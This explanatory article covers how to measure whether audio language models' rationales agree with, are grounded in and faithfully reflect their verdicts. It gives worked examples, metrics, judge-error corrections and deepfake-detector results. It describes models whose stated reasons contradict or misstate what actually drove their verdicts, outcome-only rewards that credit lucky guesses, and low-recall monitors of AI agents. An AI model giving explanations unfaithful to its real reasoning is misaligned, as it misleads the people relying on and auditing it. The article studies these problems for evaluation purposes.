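# When an audio classifier's written reasons contradict its verdict: measuring and auditing the faithfulness of model explanations

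## What does it mean for an explanation to match a classification?

An audio language model takes sound as input, through a component called an audio encoder, and answers in text. People use these models as classifiers by giving them a recording and asking for a label, such as "fake" for synthetic speech or "angry" for a speaker's mood. The final label is the verdict. An ordinary classifier returns only a label or a number, but an audio language model can also write out its reasons, called the rationale, before or after the verdict. If the user asks for the label alone, the result is a one-step answer.

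Nothing guarantees that a model's rationale supports its verdict. Suppose a speech synthesiser produces a ten-second voice message in which a man asks his bank to raise his transfer limit. The pitch barely moves, and there are no breaths. Asked whether the message is real or fake, a model writes "flat, robotic pitch and no breathing" and then answers "real".

Written reasons are worth having because somebody may need to defend the label. Xiao and Dang (2026), in *VeriSpoof*, describe an analyst who receives a voice message as evidence. A detector's score indicates that the message is probably synthetic, but the analyst also needs to know why, and "a conclusion that cannot be explained cannot be contested". Nguyen, Fleming and Le (2026), in *SARA*, a framework for stress-testing the reasoning of deepfake detectors, note that the US rule on expert evidence and the transparency requirements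 of the EU AI Act also create pressure to explain verdicts. An analyst who reads "robotic pitch" followed by "real" can see that something is wrong, but reasons that fit the verdict without having helped produce it are harder to catch. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a convincing but false account of that reasoning may be the worst case.

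### From sound to verdict

Most of these systems share one design, which *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes as a pipeline of encoder, projector and language model. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the details for one open model from Alibaba. The software first resamples the recording to 16,000 samples a second. It then computes a mel-spectrogram, a grid that records the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder, a neural network that started out as part of the speech recogniser Whisper, converts this grid into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), and a pooling step shortens the sequence so that each vector covers about 40 milliseconds. The bank message becomes roughly 250 vectors.

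A language model cannot use those vectors directly, because its own inputs are vectors that represent pieces of text. The projector converts one kind into the other. The model in *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) uses a small two-layer network for this. The resulting audio tokens go in the prompt beside the tokens of the written question. Designs differ in how many tokens they use for a given length of sound. Xiao and Dang's model represents an eight-second window with 52 tokens that follow the sound over time and 16 for what stays constant across the recording.

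From there, the system works like any other language model. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's inner layers, which process the audio and text together, from the output head, the last step, which converts the model's internal state into those probabilities. The model generates "flat" early, "breathing" some tokens later, and "real" at the end. The verdict is the last part of the same text, and no separate component compares it with what came before.

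Guo and colleagues express this as a product of two probabilities. Write A for the audio, X for the question, R for the rationale and Y for the answer, which here is the verdict:

P(R, Y | A, X) = P(R | A, X) × P(Y | A, X, R)

The model first generates a rationale from the audio and the question. It then generates a verdict from the audio, the question and the rationale. Because the audio tokens are still in the prompt at this second step, the audio can influence the verdict through the rationale or directly.

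At one extreme, P(Y | A, X, R) equals P(Y | A, X), and the label does not depend on what the rationale says. At the other, it equals P(Y | X, R), and the audio affects the label only through the rationale. A real model can fall anywhere in between, perhaps at different points for different recordings. Xiao and Dang warn that a model can decide from the audio and separately write a rationale that matches its decision. The rationale may also fail to match. In the bank message, the model may have mentioned the flat pitch in its rationale but based the label on something else, such as a telephone-line hum that it associates with genuine calls.

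Some systems give the verdict before the explanation. The model in *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) grades a language learner's speech and then justifies the grades. A rationale generated after the label cannot have influenced it, but it might still correctly describe what did.

### The tasks and how researchers score them

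Speech deepfake detectors classify a voice as genuine ("bona fide") or as the product of synthesis or voice conversion ("spoofed"). *ASVspoof 5* (2024) describes a challenge in which a detector gives each utterance a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label. An audio language model produces words, but Xiao and Dang get a score from it by taking two complete answer sentences, one for each label, and subtracting the log-probability of the "genuine" sentence from that of the "spoof" sentence. If the score is above zero, the label is spoof.

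Emotion recognition has more labels, and they are vaguer. *EmotionThinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses nine, including neutral, happy, sad, angry and fear. The evidence is mostly in the prosody, meaning pitch, loudness, rhythm and stress. An angry utterance typically has high energy and sharp intonation, while a sad one typically has low pitch and a slow pace. In pronunciation assessment, the labels are grades. Parikh and colleagues use five, from "Excellent" to "Worst", to rate a sentence's accuracy, fluency and prosody, and the accuracy of each word and speech sound. Because the grades form a scale, a rationale can differ slightly from its verdict, such as a lukewarm comment under an "Excellent", or contradict it outright.

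Audio question answering is the most general of the tasks, and deepfake detection can be posed as a case of it. The model receives a recording, a question and often a short list of candidate answers. The training data used in *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives four candidates per question. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reproduces a response from this task that is a real counterpart to the bank message. Its reasoning mentions something that "rings three times", but its answer is 2.

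Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. *A Survey on Speech Deepfake Detection* (2024) cautions that it misleads when one label is much more common than the other. A model that always answers "fake" scores 90% on a test set of 900 fake and 100 real recordings. Macro-F1 guards against this by averaging the F1 scores of the two labels. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of verdicts for that label that are right) and recall (the share of recordings with that true label that the model identifies). The always-"fake" model has an F1 of about 0.95 for the fake label and 0 for the real one, so its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

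The equal error rate (EER) needs a numerical score and a threshold that can move. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) gives the formula. For a threshold τ, let FP(τ) be the share of genuine recordings that the detector labels fake, and FN(τ) the share of fakes that it passes as genuine. Shifting τ lowers one and raises the other. At the threshold τ* where the two are closest,

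EER = (FP(τ*) + FN(τ*)) / 2

An EER of 5% means that the detector flags about one genuine recording in twenty as fake and accepts about one fake in twenty as genuine, so a lower EER is better. Papers disagree about which error to call a "miss" and which a "false alarm", but this doesn't change the EER.

None of these measures evaluates the rationale, and neither does a common training method. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several responses to a question, a rule scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. An outcome-only reward scores the final answer and its format but not the reasoning. As Fan and colleagues put it, a lucky guess then earns the same credit as careful analysis.

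### Coherence, grounding and faithfulness

The stance of a rationale is the label it supports. The stance of "flat, robotic pitch and no breathing" is "fake", because Nguyen and colleagues, drawing on research on human listeners, list both robotic flatness and missing breath as cues for synthetic speech. A longer rationale can mix stances, with one sentence about robotic pitch and another about convincing traffic noise in the background.

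Coherence, which many papers call consistency, is agreement between the rationale's stance and the verdict. Nguyen and colleagues define it without regard to whether the verdict is right. Their example of a failure, "unnatural robotic artifacts" followed by "real", resembles the bank message. They add a narrower measure, dissonance, which is the share of wrong verdicts that the rationale contradicts. The bank message counts towards dissonance because the voice is synthetic, so "real" is wrong. If a man had recorded the message in a breathless monotone, the same output would still be incoherent, but it would not count towards dissonance because "real" would be right.

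Researchers with thousands of outputs to check usually use a judge model, a second model that reads the rationale and the verdict and decides whether they agree. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026) instructs its judge to flag only reasoning that breaks off unfinished or whose conclusion conflicts with the answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct.

A judge that reads only text cannot tell whether the sounds described in the rationale are in the recording. A rationale is grounded if what it says about the sound is true of the recording. In *SEAR*, a benchmark for deepfake detection, Wan, Qin and colleagues (2026) ask for acoustic anomalies that are verifiably present in the signal. The rationale for the bank message meets this requirement, since the recording has flat pitch and no audible breaths. If the model had written "lively pitch and audible breaths" and answered "real", its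 output would have been coherent but its description false. Even a grounded rationale may not be sufficient evidence for the verdict, because some real people talk in a monotone.

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the verdict. Suppose the model writes "flat, robotic pitch and no breathing" about the bank message and this time answers "fake". The output is coherent, grounded and right, but the label may have come from a faint buzz above 7 kHz that the text never mentions. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that likewise distinguishes a sound argument for the right answer from an accurate description of how the model got there.

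Testing whether the verdict depends on the written reasons requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the audio or the rationale to see whether the verdict changes. For example, one could replace the written reasons with "lively pitch and audible breaths" and have the model choose again. If the answer is still "fake", the verdict did not depend on the text. Even this evidence is indirect, because nobody can watch the decision being made. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that the available tests are proxies which rest on different assumptions. Because an explanation in words simplifies what the model computed, Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful it is, and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

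A rationale can be faithful but incoherent. A model trained on many genuine recordings of people reading aloud in a dull voice might learn to associate flat pitch with real speech. When it labels a clip "real" and cites "flat pitch", it gives its actual reason, even though flat pitch seems to suggest fake speech. A model that chose the label because of telephone hum could write exactly the same explanation, so reading the text can't show which of the two is faithful.

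Plausibility, finally, is how convincing a rationale is to a reader. It implies none of the other properties. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human ratings to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A true explanation can also be unconvincing if it refers to something that a lay reader cannot hear and has no reason to believe.

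Each row of the table gives a version of the bank message, and all the versions are synthetic. The third column contains information that users never see. "Correct" describes the verdict, and "plausible" means plausible to a lay reader who has both the rationale and the verdict.

| Rationale | Verdict | What produced the verdict | Coherent | Grounded | Faithful | Correct | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
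| Flat, robotic pitch and no breathing | real | telephone hum | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Flat, robotic pitch and no breathing | real | flat pitch, which the model links to real speech | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Flat, robotic pitch and no breathing | fake | buzz above 7 kHz | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Lively pitch and audible breaths | real | the written reasons | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
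| Lively pitch and audible breaths | fake | buzz above 7 kHz | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Buzz above 7 kHz, typical of a synthesiser | fake | buzz above 7 kHz, as written | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

An outcome-only reward would pay the same for all three "fake" verdicts, including the one that follows a description of breaths nobody took.

Papers use these words differently, so their headline claims are easy to misread. Parikh and colleagues use "plausibility" for agreement between the tone of a rationale and the sentence's grade, and "faithfulness" for agreement between the details it mentions and their grades. Where the grades are the model's own, both amount to coherence. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) use "faithfulness" both for faithfulness to the audio, which is mostly grounding, and for faithfulness to the final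 answer, which is the sense used above. Xiao and Dang call a rationale grounded when every statement in it comes with a check that does not involve the model. A rationale can meet this definition and still contain false statements, because the definition only requires each statement to be testable.

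## How can one measure whether a rationale supports its verdict?

Coherence is easier to measure than grounding or faithfulness because the rationale and the verdict are both text, so they can be compared without listening to the recording. The hard part is deciding which label a rationale supports, and how to treat one that supports both labels or neither. These choices can double the measured contradiction rate.

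### Scoring one aspect at a time

In SARA, Nguyen and colleagues prompt the model to discuss six aspects of the speech in turn before it gives a verdict:

- prosody: tone, pitch and emotion
- disfluency: hesitations, stuttering and fillers such as "um"
- speed
- speaking style: articulation, accent, and whether the speech sounds scripted
- liveliness: breathing and mouth noises
- quality: background noise, static, clipping, or a suspiciously sterile silence

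They took this list from a study of human listeners, in which 1,212 participants gave 24,240 written answers.

A second language model then reads the rationale. It is a version of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small text model, that Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned for the job. It gives each aspect a stance, p, which is 0 if the passage presents evidence that the audio is fake and 1 if it presents evidence that the audio is real. There is no third option. With the verdict v coded the same way, and r_i standing for the passage on aspect i, the basic quantity is

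E(r_i, v) = 1 if p_i = v, and 0 otherwise

Coherence and dissonance are both averages of this indicator:

Coherence_i = average of E(r_i, v) over all recordings

Dissonance_i = average of 1 − E(r_i, v) over the recordings with a wrong verdict

A passage's stance depends on what it argues, regardless of what the cue usually means. Nguyen and colleagues reproduce two rationales from their training data that interpret the same cue in opposite ways. In the rationale for a fake recording, perfectly fluent speech without fillers is "a significant red flag". In the rationale for a real recording, fluent speech without fillers is typical of a calm speaker. Both count as coherent because each supports its verdict. A model could therefore get a perfect score by interpreting the same observation in whichever way suits its verdict.

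The table applies the method to five invented recordings. F marks a passage that supports "fake", and R marks one that supports "real". Recording D is the bank message, which has flat pitch and no breathing but an ordinary pace and a believable telephone hum.

| Recording | True label | Verdict | Prosody | Disfluency | Speed | Style | Liveliness | Quality | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
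| A | fake | fake | F | F | F | F | F | F | 6 of 6 agree |
| B | fake | fake | F | F | R | F | F | R | 4 of 6 agree |
| C | real | real | R | R | R | R | R | F | 5 of 6 agree |
| D | fake | real | F | F | R | R | F | R | 3 of 6 agree |
| E | real | fake | R | F | F | R | F | F | 4 of 6 agree |
| **Coherence** | | | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 22 of 30 agree (73%) |
| **Dissonance** | | | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 5 of 12 conflict (42%) |

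Prosody and quality have the same coherence, but their passages contradict the verdict on different recordings. The prosody passages contradict it only on D and E, where it is wrong, so a reader who trusted them over the verdict would have corrected both mistakes. The quality passages contradict it only on B and C, where it is right, and a reader who trusted them over the verdict would have been wrong about four of the five recordings.

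### How accuracy affects coherence

Since every verdict is either right or wrong, overall coherence is a weighted average of the coherence in those two groups. Let a be the accuracy, C₊ the coherence on correct verdicts and D the dissonance. A share D of the wrong verdicts conflicts with the rationale, so a share 1 − D agrees with it. Overall coherence is therefore

C = a × C₊ + (1 − a) × (1 − D)

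In the table, three of the five verdicts are right, 15 of the 18 stances on those three recordings agree with the verdict, and dissonance is 5/12. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.833 + 0.4 × 0.583 = 0.733, which matches the direct count of 22 out of 30. The formula works for a single aspect or all six together, as long as every quantity comes from the same recordings.

Higher coherence is therefore not always better. If a model reaches 100% coherence, its dissonance is zero, and every wrong verdict comes with a rationale that supports it. Nguyen and colleagues themselves ask whether anyone wants the reasoning to agree with an error.

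Overall coherence is therefore also a poor measure of dissonance when the model is accurate. A model with 98% accuracy and 95% coherence on its correct verdicts would have an overall coherence of 95.1% if none of its wrong verdicts conflicted with their rationales, and 93.1% if all of them did. Dissonance has to be measured separately, on the wrong verdicts, and there may be few of them. This model would give only 20 wrong verdicts in a thousand recordings, so a dissonance of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

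The most useful thing to publish is the four-way split of responses by correctness and coherence, because all the other figures follow from it. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, do this for a vision-language model that answers visual puzzles after training with an outcome-only reward:

| | Reasoning and answer consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 62.55% | 12.90% |
| Wrong answer | 20.95% | 3.60% |

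Accuracy is 75.5%, coherence is 83.5%, and dissonance is 14.7% (3.60 / 24.55). The reasoning also fails to support 17% of the right answers, a figure that can't be calculated from accuracy and coherence alone.

When there are only two labels, dissonance has an extra meaning. Suppose that the verdict is wrong and the stance differs from it. The stance must then be the other label, which is the right one. Dissonance is therefore also the share of wrong verdicts for which the rationale named the right class. Likewise, a stance that conflicts with a correct verdict must be wrong. The share of stances that are right is

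a × C₊ + (1 − a) × D

which comes to 20 out of 30 in the first table, or 67%, compared with 60% for the verdicts.

Dissonance can be high even if the model never detected the fakes it failed to flag. If a coin toss decided each rationale's stance, half of the stances would be right, and dissonance would be 50%. A model whose rationales always support "fake" could score even higher. If 80% of its errors were fakes that it had labeled real, its dissonance would be 80%.

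When there are more than two labels, the verdict and the rationale can contradict each other and both be wrong. An emotion model might answer "sad" and write a rationale that argues for "angry" when the speaker is afraid.

### Judges that read the whole rationale

Other researchers ask for one judgement per response instead of six. The simplest design is a yes-or-no question. *Escape the Language Prior* uses a larger Qwen3 model as the judge, which receives the reasoning and the answer and outputs a single word. This takes little compute, but it doesn't record what conclusion the judge attributed to the reasoning.

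Cao and colleagues get that record by having GPT-5 work in steps that a person can check. It copies out the conclusion that the reasoning reaches, then the final answer, and then decides whether the two mean the same thing. The instructions also cover awkward cases, such as negation, spatial relations described from the opposite viewpoint, and near misses like "orange" and "light orange", which count as different colours. On the evaluation benchmarks, Cao and colleagues withhold the correct answer from GPT-5 and tell it not to use outside knowledge to guess, because it might otherwise report that the reasoning reached the correct answer when it did not.

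*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar judge for questions about images. In one example, the reasoning concludes that a line is about 5 cm long, but the final answer is 4, a clear contradiction. Another example is more debatable. The model solves 2z − 15 = 7 and gets 11, which is not among the options. It then "rechecks", declares that z is 12, and picks that option. The judge marked this as inconsistent because the working had led to 11. Under Cao and colleagues' instructions, which use the value the reasoning finally concludes with, the response would probably pass. I would use the stricter rule to find answers without real support, but the two rules measure different things, so their rates aren't comparable.

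Jia and colleagues combine this judgement with correctness in a measure they call strict accuracy, the share of responses that are both right and consistent. This is the term a × C₊ in the formula above. Averaged over five benchmarks, their starting model has an accuracy of 49.0% and a strict accuracy of 45.2%, so about 92% of its right answers have consistent reasoning.

Large judge models are slow and expensive to run on hundreds of thousands of responses. Cao and colleagues wanted a judge fast enough to supply a training reward, so they built an entailment classifier, a small model that decides whether one text follows from another. The premise is the question and the reasoning, and the hypothesis is "The final answer is" followed by the model's answer. They trained the classifier on four fifths of about 90,000 responses labelled by GPT-5 and tested it on the rest. It matched GPT-5's label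 87.3% of the time. Among the responses GPT-5 had labelled inconsistent, it caught 97.5% of those about puzzles but only 75.7% of those about maths. These scores measure how well the classifier imitates GPT-5, including any mistakes GPT-5 makes regularly.

Entailment also suits audio rationales poorly. Reasoning about a maths problem usually ends by stating the answer, so a proposed answer either follows or it doesn't. An audio rationale such as "flat, robotic pitch and no breathing" makes the verdict "fake" more likely without strictly implying it. A classifier for audio rationales therefore needs training examples in which such evidence counts as support.

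### Inferring the label from the rationale

A yes-or-no judge is too lenient when there are many labels. Suppose an emotion model writes "low pitch, slow pace, soft voice" and answers "sad". A judge would probably accept this, but it might have accepted "neutral" just as readily.

A harder test is to hide the verdict and ask a reader, either a person or a model, to infer it from the rationale alone. The reader chooses from the list of labels or answers "cannot tell". The score is the share of recordings for which the reader picks the classifier's verdict. With EmotionThinker's nine emotions, random guessing among the labels would score 11%. A table of the reader's choices against the verdicts also shows which labels the rationales fail to separate. If readers often choose "neutral" when the verdict is "sad", the rationales probably lack whatever distinguishes the two.

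If the rationale names the label outright ("so the speaker sounds sad"), the reader only has to copy it, so the label should be hidden first. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) describes a different test with similar problems. The researchers asked text models which words mattered for a classification, hid those words, and checked whether the models could still classify the text. They replaced each hidden word with a marker, since deleting it could leave an ungrammatical sentence that would confuse the model. They also allowed the answer "unknown" and ran the second classification in a new session so that the earlier conversation could not influence it. The same precautions make sense here, although hiding the word "sad" helps little if the rationale also mentions a mournful tone.

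"Cannot tell" answers should be counted separately, because a vague rationale is a different fault from a contradictory one. When the labels form a scale, as in pronunciation grading, the distance between the inferred and actual grades is more informative than the share of exact matches.

### Mixed evidence, missing conclusions and unbalanced labels

In recording B, the model correctly answers "fake" but describes the speed and the sound quality as natural. That description may be accurate, since a good synthesiser can speak at a normal pace, but SARA's scoring still counts two contradictions out of six. Even a passage that describes the pace as ordinary and uninformative has to be assigned one stance or the other. An honest account of mixed evidence therefore scores lower than a one-sided one. A developer who pushed coherence towards 100% could end up with a model that leaves out observations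 that conflict with its verdict.

Adding a neutral stance would help, as would scoring the rationale as a whole alongside its parts. If the majority of the six stances decides the overall stance, recordings A, B, C and E are coherent and D is a tie, a rather different result from 73%.

Some rationales never reach a conclusion, and researchers disagree about how to count them. Cao and colleagues treat a missing conclusion as inconsistent, and *Escape the Language Prior* does the same for reasoning that breaks off. Jia and colleagues instruct their judge to treat a response without a marked final answer as consistent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses contradict themselves and another 150 lack a conclusion. The inconsistency rate is 25% if the incomplete responses count as inconsistent, 10% if they count as consistent, and 11.8% if the researcher excludes them.

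The smallest model that Cao and colleagues tested got 51% of one set of visual puzzles right, with an inconsistency rate of 100%. They note that small models may write incomplete or empty reasoning, which is a more likely explanation than the model contradicting itself every time. For a larger model on a maths benchmark, they report an inconsistency rate of 15.8% in the main results, but the rate calculated from their four-way split is 60.7%. A different treatment of incomplete responses might account for the gap.

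Unbalanced labels cause a subtler problem. Suppose that a model's stances are "fake" 90% of the time and its verdicts are "fake" 90% of the time, but that the two have nothing to do with each other. Both will be "fake" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both "real" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

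κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.82 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0. If the observed agreement were 91%, κ would be 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. In the table of five recordings, 60% of the stances and 60% of the verdicts are "fake", so chance agreement is 52%. The coherence of 73% therefore gives a κ of 0.44.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction when one label is very rare. For example, stance and verdict might both be "fake" for 950 of 1,000 recordings and both "real" for 10, with 20 disagreements each way. They agree 96% of the time, yet κ is only 0.31. Also reporting coherence separately for each verdict helps locate the problem. Here it is 98% for "fake" verdicts and 33% for "real" ones. For the unrelated stances and verdicts above, the figures would be 90% and 10%.

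### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Judges make mistakes too, and the usual check is to compare them with people. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o-mini to judge three versions of a vision-language model on two benchmarks, and had human experts assess 50 responses from each benchmark. The experts' consistency rates were higher than the judge's in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.7 points. The small gaps are mildly reassuring, but in a sample of 50, one response changes the rate by two points. Similar overall rates also don't show that the judge and the experts flagged the same responses.

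Nguyen and colleagues checked the classifier more directly. They labelled 100 rationales themselves, kept them out of the training data, and compared the classifier's stances with their own. The micro-averaged F1, which pools the decisions on all six aspects, was 95.19%. Even a few errors can distort the measured rate of contradiction, because with only two stances, every mistake turns an agreement into a contradiction or the reverse. Suppose the classifier gets 5% of stances wrong at random, and 5% of passages truly conflict with the verdict. Out of 1,000 passages, it will flag about 48 of the 50 real conflicts, but also about 48 of the 950 passages that agree. The measured rate is then 9.5%, almost twice the true one, and half the flags are false.

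The classifier may also do worse on rationales from other systems. In the published example for a fake recording, most passages end by stating that a voice synthesiser probably generated the speech, which makes their stance easy to identify. Because the classifier reads the entire rationale at once, the concluding paragraph might also influence how it classifies vague passages, which would make coherence look higher than it is.

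Jia and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's decisions by hand, 20 from each of five benchmarks. For spotting inconsistent responses, they report a recall of over 85% and a precision of over 90%. These two numbers are enough for a simple correction. If the judge flags a share q of all responses, then q × precision is the share that it flags correctly. Those correct flags cover only part of the true inconsistencies, and recall is the size of that part. So

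true rate = q × precision / recall

If the judge flags 10% of responses, the corrected rate is 10% × 0.90 / 0.85, or about 10.6%, which is close to the flagged rate because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out.

The correction assumes that precision and recall are the same in the full data as in the sample, and that the sample is large enough to estimate them precisely. A hundred responses may be too few. If ten of them were inconsistent and the judge flagged nine of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 9% to 16%.

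Precision also changes with how common inconsistency is. On maths problems, Cao and colleagues' entailment classifier catches 75.7% of inconsistent responses and passes 86.1% of consistent ones. About half of the maths responses in its test set are inconsistent, which gives a precision of 84%. If only 10% of responses were inconsistent, the same classifier would flag 20% of them with a precision of 38%. Correcting that 20% with the precision from the test set would give an estimate of 22%, although the true rate is 10%.

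The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978, avoids this by replacing precision with specificity, the share of consistent responses that the judge passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways in which a flag can arise. Let θ be the true rate, p the share of responses that the judge flags, Se the recall (also called sensitivity) and Sp the specificity. Then

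p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the maths classifier, this brings the 20% back down to about 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends making the same correction and reporting a confidence interval.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that, without a correction, a judge with fixed error rates overestimates how often a rare problem occurs and underestimates how often a common one does. For the maths classifier, the estimate goes from too high to too low at a true rate of about 36%.

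*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimator becomes unstable when its denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is small, which happens when the judge is not much better than chance. The estimator can also give impossible results. If the maths classifier flagged only 10% of a new set of responses, the corrected rate would be −6%. Unless sampling error explained the negative rate, the classifier's error rates must have changed since the test.

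The judge's error rates can change when the rationales change, so reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge is equally reliable on all of them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* recommends sampling the validation items the same way as the data, in case the judge is less accurate on some kinds of item. For dissonance, this means checking the judge on rationales that accompany wrong verdicts, which are rare in a random sample from an accurate model.

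*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to carry the uncertainty through to the final figure. Its judge decides whether two comments on a scientific paper make a similar point, with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The analysis repeats the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It samples whole papers because comments on the same paper are related. The spread of the 10,000 results gives the confidence interval. For SARA's scores, one would resample whole recordings, because the six stances in one rationale are not independent.

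If a judge misses most of the cases it is meant to detect, correcting its results cannot produce a reliable estimate of the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions and have a recall of only about 20%. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on its specificity. If it flags none, the result sets no upper limit on the true rate, and the only way to get one is for people to check a sample by hand.

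## How often do rationale and verdict disagree in audio classifiers?

SARA gives the most detailed measurements, which are for deepfake detectors. On unaltered recordings, between 7% and 29% of the passages in the detectors' rationales supported the label opposite to the verdict, depending on the model. There is less evidence for other tasks. One study of language learners' speech found almost no outright contradictions. Developers of emotion recognisers have mostly rated the quality of rationales instead of counting contradictions. For audio question answering, there is a telling example but no measured rate of contradiction.

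### Five open models on clean deepfake recordings

Nguyen and colleagues tested their models on ASVspoof 2019, a benchmark that labels recordings as real or fake but doesn't explain the labels, so they had to create rationales for training. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the first ones, following the six aspects of speech. The researchers then repeatedly fine-tuned an audio model on the rationales and had it generate new ones, using Qwen2-Audio to produce the main training set. Starting from Gemini's rationales gave better results than starting from 100 that the researchers had labelled themselves. They suspect that models adapt more easily to the regular structure of machine-written text than to the correctness of human reasoning.

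All five models were then fine-tuned to reproduce the rationales and verdicts. In both published training examples, every passage supports the label. The coherence scores therefore partly reflect how well each model learned a template in which reasons and verdict match. Without this training, the same models might behave quite differently.

The table gives the results in percent. Where the baseline varied slightly between experiments, the coherence and dissonance figures are averages.

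| Model | Accuracy, one-step answer | Accuracy with rationale | Accuracy with rationale, second figure | Coherence | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 92.1 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 93.0 | 16.0 |
| Phi-4 | 97.8 | 96.4 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 16.7 |
| Granite | 99.9 | 96.1 | 82.1 | 88.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 98.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 | 86.2 | 46.0 |
| Gemma | 99.9 | 95.6 | 77.3 | 70.6 | 83.4 |

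Granite, Phi-4 and Gemma became less accurate when they wrote a rationale, losing 3.2 points on average, although the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Qwen2-Audio barely changed, and Audio-Flamingo-3 gained almost five points. The losses were mostly on real speech. Granite's F1 fell from 99.4% to 78.4% for real recordings and from 99.9% to 97.9% for fake ones.

Coherence is an average over single passages, so it doesn't give the share of rationales that contain a conflict. Audio-Flamingo-3's coherence of 93% means that 7% of its passages conflict with the verdict. The share of its rationales with a conflict could be anywhere from 7%, if those passages are concentrated in as few rationales as possible, to 42%, if each is in a different rationale. For Granite, the range is 12% to 72%.

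Some of the conflicts are probably mistakes by the stance classifier. If it gets a random 5% of stances wrong, the true conflict rate would be about 2% instead of 7% for Audio-Flamingo-3, and about 10% instead of 14% for Qwen2-Audio. Gemma's rate would only fall from 29% to 27%, so classifier error can't explain why Gemma does so much worse than the others.

### Two accuracies for the same model

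The two columns for accuracy with a rationale both cover unaltered recordings, so their figures should be similar. But they are 95.6% and 77.3% for Gemma, and 96.1% and 82.1% for Granite. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the difference, though a different mix of real and fake recordings would account for much of it.

Granite's near-perfect one-step scores imply that only about one recording in ten was real in the first test. Given that mix, its accuracy and F1 scores with a rationale imply that it labelled about a third of the real recordings "fake" but less than 1% of the fakes "real". On a test set with equal numbers of each, the same error rates would give an accuracy of about 84%, close to the reported 82.1%. The same calculation gives about 92% for Phi-4, compared with a reported 88.8%. Gemma's scores are harder to reconcile. Even if all its errors were real recordings labelled "fake",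 its accuracy on a balanced set would be about 79%, and its published F1 for real speech is too high for all its errors to be of that kind.

Whether Gemma's contradictions signal mistakes depends on which accuracy figure is used. About 29% of its rationales conflict with the verdict, and its dissonance is 83%. If its accuracy is 77.3%, wrong verdicts account for 19 of those 29 percentage points, and the rationales agree with 86% of the right verdicts. A contradiction would then be a fairly good sign that Gemma had made a mistake. If its accuracy is the headline 95.6%, wrong verdicts account for only 4 of the 29 points, and most contradictions accompany correct answers. The lower figure is the better one to use because Nguyen and colleagues report it alongside the coherence scores.

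### Grades for language learners

Parikh and colleagues trained a model to assess second-language speech. It generates its rationale after its grades, which makes it easier for the two to agree. The test recordings come from SpeechOcean762, a set of English sentences read aloud by Mandarin-speaking children and adults. A separate text model classified the tone of each rationale as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers compared this tone with the audio model's grade for the accuracy of the sentence, sorted into the same three categories.

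| Model's own grade | Negative rationale | Neutral rationale | Positive rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Neutral | 10.8% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| Positive | 0.0% | 8.9% | 91.1% |

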